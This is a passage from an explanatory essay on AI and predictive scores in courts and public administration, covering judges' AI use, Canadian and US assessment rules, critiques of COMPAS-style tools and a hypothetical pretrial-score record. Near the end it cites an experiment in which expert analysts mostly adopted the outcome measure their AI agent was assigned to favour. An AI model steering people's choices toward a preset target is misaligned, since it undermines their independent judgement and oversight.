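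The experimental conditions also made the judges look worse than they probably are. They had no clerks, no colleagues to consult and little time. A model that flagged the relevant date might have corrected many of their errors without replacing the judges. But giving judges good information doesn't always improve their decisions, as the trial of risk scores in Dane County showed.

Posner and Saran suggest only that machines could decide low-stakes disputes under rules that people apply mechanically and broadly accept, with human judges reviewing the results. Wyoming's accident rule seems a reasonable candidate, but a dispute over a $500,000 difference in damages is not low-stakes.

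### What courts allow

American federal judges largely set the AI policy for their own chambers. In a survey dated March 2026, one in three permitted or encouraged their staff to use AI, nearly 18% discouraged it and 20% formally prohibited it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports that 61.6% of the judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% used one daily. Only 112 judges replied, 22.3% of those asked, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

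These figures concern assistance, not automated rulings. One federal appeals judge disclosed in an opinion that they had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the question did not decide the case. Avery (2026) recounts that Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal in England described using generative AI to help draft opinions as early as 2023. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, considers American judges' current options unsatisfactory and proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, where they could test the strongest models.

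The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any system meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Its preamble states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. The preamble guides how courts read the Act but does not itself create a duty. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so a European court's use of such a tool depends for now mainly on national law and data protection rules.

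Some courts elsewhere have gone further. According to Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, courts in numerous countries have begun to adopt automated adjudicators.

Private arbitration may be the first place where machines decide many disputes. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform, and Posner expects AI to spread there before it does in the courts. The objection that a machine lacks authority to decide is weaker in arbitration, because an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement. This reply is strong when two companies choose a machine to settle an invoice dispute, but much weaker when a customer agrees to one by ticking a box, perhaps without knowing that a machine will decide.

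## Procedures that report performance and permissibility separately

GPT-5 applied the law correctly in all 200 rulings it made on a car accident, but it had no authority to decide a case. An agency that buys a tool because it tested well can easily overlook whether the law permits its use. Researchers and governments have designed several procedures to prevent this, mostly for tools that predict what people will do. The procedures differ in what they test, who does the testing and whether a bad result stops the project.

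### A presumption against prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make the most demanding proposal. They are concerned with tools that use machine learning to predict a person's future, where someone then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they chose eight consequential tools, including COMPAS, and looked for seven flaws in each:

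- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is moving to another city.
- The tool may predict the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people it scores may differ from the people in its data. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the records behind the tool.
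- The future may be hard to predict. The health software company Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a later study found 0.63.
- Error rates will differ between groups that have different base rates, and no adjustment can equalise all of them.
- A proper appeal process uses up much of the time that the tool saves.
- People adapt to the tool. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need a beating to send them a message, and most defendants can guess the safer answer.

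The researchers report evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight tools, or 56 combinations. In 34 of these, including all seven for the life insurance tool, the evidence is partial, or comes from a similar tool or the researchers' own reasoning. They attribute this to developers' secrecy, with some justification, but they have still shown only that the flaws are common, not that they are universal.

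Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools should count as illegitimate until their developers justify them. They supply 27 questions, and developers who can't answer them satisfactorily "should not be permitted to move forward". This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which critics have to show that a tool does harm. They would be less strict where little is at stake, such as when a travel agency predicts who will want a holiday.

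### Questions before anyone builds a model

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, would first ask whether a model is appropriate at all. They object that a typical ethics checklist starts with whether the team has done everything necessary before release, which assumes that there will be a release.

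In one exercise, a team imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future. Staff at a child-welfare hotline, who decide which calls to investigate, might ask it whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. The team then compares that question with the outcomes in its records. One outcome is whether somebody calls the hotline about the child again, but people can call about a child who is safe, and they call more often about poor families and families of colour. Another is whether the authorities remove the child from home, which the records show only for cases that staff investigated. If neither outcome is close enough to what the staff want to know, the team has a reason to stop before writing any code.

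Coston and colleagues suggest that an independent board could review the answers, much as ethics boards review medical research. But they only outline the idea, and they don't specify any answer that would end a project.

In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a score can improve things only by changing decisions, so evaluators should measure whether decisions and outcomes change after an agency introduces it. The best evidence would come from randomised trials like the one in Dane County. Coston, Wang and Kapoor are among the co-authors, so the three proposals are less independent than they look.

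Their approach also affects what a developer should predict. Many American homelessness services use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to rank people by their risk of returning to homelessness without more help. Suppose a city has 100 places. It could house 100 people whose risk would fall from 80% to 70%, which would prevent 10 returns to homelessness, or 100 others whose risk would fall from 50% to 20%, which would prevent 30. A city might still choose the first group because its need is greater. Raji and colleagues accept that as a reasonable value, but they object to a city making the choice by accident when it adopts a questionnaire that somebody else designed.

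### Government procedures

Canada has the most developed official procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026) is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of that maximum places the system in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Higher levels bring stricter duties. For example, outside experts must review any system at level II or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

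The total can hide the most important answers. Suppose a department gives the highest-risk answer to every question about the decision and its effects on people, and the lowest-risk answer to everything else. It gets 60 points, or 36%, which is level II, "moderate impact". The total also includes whether a project needs new legal authority, in an area worth at most 22 points. Departments must separately consult their lawyers, which is a better safeguard. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which can make a system look safer than it would if the department knew the risk.

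Good safeguards can also lower a system's level. A system with 135 risk points is at level IV, but if its department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, a 15% deduction moves it to level III, where the duties may be lighter.

Before the revisions proposed in 2024, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required departments to test data and models for bias before launch, but that clause did not mention accuracy. A draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added accuracy to the clause, along with a duty to record when staff overrule the system.

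The US federal rules, as written, require more. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

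An agency might try to avoid these rules by arguing that its staff treat a score as only one consideration. The memorandum binds only executive agencies, so courts that use bail scores don't have to follow it.

| Procedure | What evaluators test | Who tests | Does a bad result stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven common flaws | Developers answer, critics can challenge them | It should, but nobody has a duty to enforce this |
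| Coston and colleagues | Whether the data can measure what decision-makers care about | Developers, managers, frontline staff and residents | Only if they decide to stop |
| Raji and colleagues | Whether the tool changes decisions and outcomes | The agency and researchers | They set no rule |
| Canada's assessment | Risks and safeguards, added up | The department itself | No, a high score brings more duties |
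| US memorandum | Performance, impact, oversight and appeals | The agency itself | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |

### Whether assessments have stopped anything

It is hard to find a system that Canada's assessment has stopped, but an early assessment could persuade a department to drop a project without the public ever knowing. Departments complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, and must publish only the final version.

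The published assessments seem to have done little for the people affected. Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort visitor visa applications by risk, and has published its assessment and an expert review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasise transparency and safeguards, but the applicants could not tell how officials had reached decisions and tried to work it out from one another's experiences. The assessment also did not adequately capture the harm done by long waits. People who post about visas may be more frustrated than other applicants, but a better-informed department would have made clear to them how it reached its decisions.

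*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might go wrong. The questionnaire asked only for the general type of training data.

Outside pressure has been more effective. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis tool after the unfavourable study and a series of news reports. Wang and colleagues recount that Oregon withdrew a tool that helped decide which families to investigate after critics found racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations abandon algorithms, covers the lawsuit over SyRI and a university laboratory's critique of an Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancy.

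Review before launch can work too. American transplant officials considered ranking kidney patients by how many years of life a transplant would add. The proposal failed partly because patients whose kidneys failed young would have ranked higher, which would have weakened their incentive to look after their kidneys. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of the city's own pilot. Both reviews produced a specific finding that the people in charge could not easily ignore, and those people had the power to reject the plan.

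### A record for a pretrial score

Suppose a county wants to show judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial. The hypothetical record below has six entries and no total.

| Entry | Finding | Who answers | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The bail statute lets judges consider the risk of a new crime and see a score, but not jail someone on a score alone | County's lawyer, with a reply from the public defender | Bars use |
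| Permitted inputs | Eight inputs are lawful, but the ninth counts juvenile arrests that state law seals | County's lawyer, with a reply from the public defender | Bars use until the developer removes the input and retests the score |
| Validity | AUC of 0.65 on 5,000 released defendants in this county. Police arrested 34% of the 1,000 with the highest scores and 17% of the rest. Nobody knows how well the score predicts crime | Outside statistician | Bars use if there is no local test, or if a simple rule based on age and record does as well |
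| Group errors | False positive rate of 24% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Of those flagged, police arrested 35% and 32% | Outside statistician | No automatic bar, but the county's judges must accept or reject the gap in public and give reasons |
| Effects on decisions | Judges who saw the score jailed 260 of 1,000 defendants, and judges who did not jailed 200 of 1,000. Police arrested 150 and 155 people before trial | Independent researchers | Ends use unless the county can show a benefit |
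| Means of appeal | Defendants receive the inputs and points before the hearing and can correct them | Public defender | Bars use until defendants can do this |

The project cannot proceed while the tool uses sealed arrests, however good its AUC. The developer can fix this but must then repeat the tests, because the AUC of 0.65 was measured on the version with the unlawful input.

Differences in error rates between groups do not automatically disqualify a tool, because a score that means the same thing for both groups will usually have unequal false positive rates, as with COMPAS. A fixed limit on that gap would therefore rule out most such scores. That might be the right policy, but somebody should adopt it openly rather than leave it to a statistician who picks the limit.

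The effects entry is the hardest to judge. The 60 extra people in jail are too many to put down to chance. If they were typical of the people with the highest scores, jailing them should have prevented about 20 arrests. The county recorded five fewer arrests, but a trial of this size can't distinguish a reduction of 20 from none. The score therefore fails if the county must show a benefit, but survives if its critics must show that there is none. Requiring the county to show a benefit seems better for a tool that helps to jail people who are legally innocent. Even a reduction of 20 arrests would mean jailing three people for each arrest prevented.

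Adding the entries into a single score would hide this information. If an evaluator marked each of the six entries out of ten, a tool with no legal basis could score zero on that entry and nine on the other five, for a total of 45. A lawful tool that scored seven on every entry would total 42.

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes an evaluation record for language models in fields such as criminal justice that avoids part of this problem. A model must reach a minimum on every measure as well as on average, and the record treats stopping without release as a legitimate result. But the team that deploys the model sets the minimums, and can set one to zero. Minimums also suit only things that come in degrees, so a minimum score for legal authority would make no sense.

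### Whether the two can be separated

A critic could say that the separation between entries in this record is an illusion, because value judgments have already shaped the figures in the validity entry. One such judgment is the decision to predict arrests. Suppose that 1,000 people are released in each of two neighbourhoods and 200 in each commit a new crime. Police catch 120 offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 60 in the other. A score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests gives the first group an average risk of 12% and the second 6%, although the two groups are equally likely to offend. A statistician could truthfully report perfect calibration while the county treated one neighbourhood as twice as dangerous as the other.

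The choice of data raises the same difficulty. The Pennsylvania child-welfare tool drew on records of public services, so it had more information about poor families than about families who paid for private treatment. Deciding which errors matter is also a value judgement. Many people don't separate accuracy from fairness. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Respondents regarded unfair results as failures of accuracy, and the trade-offs they accepted between fairness, privacy and security depended on the setting.

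A November 2026 study shows how easily such a choice can go unnoticed. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictive tools in child welfare, healthcare and job training. In each case, officials had already helped some of the people in the data.

Suppose a hotline received 1,000 similar calls. Staff investigated 800 and helped the families, and someone called again about 80 of them (10%). Staff took no action on the other 200, and someone called again about 80 of those (40%). A model trained on all the records would estimate a 16% risk for such a family, so ignoring the call would look safe. But staff need to know the risk if they do nothing, which is closer to 40%. A model trained only on the 200 would give that figure, provided that the records contain everything relevant that staff considered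 when choosing whom to investigate.

When Zhang and Coston described only the data and the setting, none of the six older models got this right for child welfare or healthcare. Five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, got it right in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. In another 57% of the child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem but wrote code that didn't solve it, though most of those answers included a warning. When the researchers explained in plain words how the help affected outcomes and how officials would use the predictions, the newer models got at least 99% of answers right and the older ones 51% to 57%. Also stating the target in plain words raised the older models' results to between 56% and 79%, and stating it formally, along with the assumption needed to estimate it, raised them to at least 93%.

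Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six older models tested, graded the answers. The researchers checked a sample of the grades but did not run the code. The result for job training was much better (78% for the newer models without any explanation), perhaps because that dataset is famous and appeared in the models' training data.

A human analyst might not notice the wrong target either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

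This supports the critic's claim that values come first, but it also shows why separate answers are possible. Once Zhang and Coston had stated their target, they could check whether a piece of code was designed to predict it, and a person who disliked the target could have done the same check and reached the same result. In the healthcare test, the target was a patient's future cost without extra care, which the researchers concede is a poor measure of need. A model could therefore pass the test perfectly and still help to build a tool like the one that gave too little care to Black patients. Evidence about whether the code predicts cost without extra care doesn't answer whether a hospital should choose patients by cost, or vice versa.

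The same is true of the county's score. A judge who thinks that predicted arrests can justify jail and a judge who thinks they never can should agree that the AUC for arrests is 0.65. For that figure to be honest, the validity entry must say that it concerns arrests, who chose arrests and why. An entry that said "65% accurate at predicting crime" would have smuggled one judge's view into the measurement. (It would also have confused accuracy with AUC.)

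This reply has limits. No neutral standard determines how much accuracy is enough, so the minimum in the validity entry is itself a value judgement. Later entries also depend on earlier ones. Coston and colleagues argue that fairness figures mean little if the model predicts the wrong thing, and in the two neighbourhoods above, equal error rates for arrests would not mean equal treatment of offenders. Somebody also has to decide which facts are worth collecting. If a county never measures needless detention, its record will have a large gap even if everything in it is factual.

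### What a long checklist leaves in place

Some people worry instead that this scrutiny protects bad human decisions. A Canadian department must answer 106 questions about an automated system but none about an official who refuses applications on instinct. If the county's score would really have let judges release ten more people a month without any increase in crime, a year spent on reviews would keep 120 people in jail unnecessarily. Public opinion won't correct the imbalance, since Bosri and colleagues' respondents preferred human decisions in three of the four settings.

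The worry is a good reason to keep the same record for human decisions. The county's trial provides part of it, since the judges who did not see the score jailed 200 people in 1,000 and police arrested 155. Some entries would reflect poorly on the judges. Nobody has validated a judge's instinct, and a defendant can correct a wrong number of arrests on a form more easily than a judge's wrong impression. Wang and colleagues partly accept this point, because they allow that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would also do serious harm. That concession weakens their presumption, because applying it then requires knowing how well the alternative works.

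Checking the law first can also save time. A lawyer can check legal authority and inputs in days, without any data, so the county should do that before it pays for a trial. It then has to complete the slow and expensive entries only for tools it could lawfully use.

Comparing a score only with unaided judges would still leave out cheaper options. If the aim is to get people to court, the county could help defendants attend, as Wang and colleagues suggest, instead of punishing them for a predicted absence. For scarce benefits such as college places, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, but they doubt this would suit bail.
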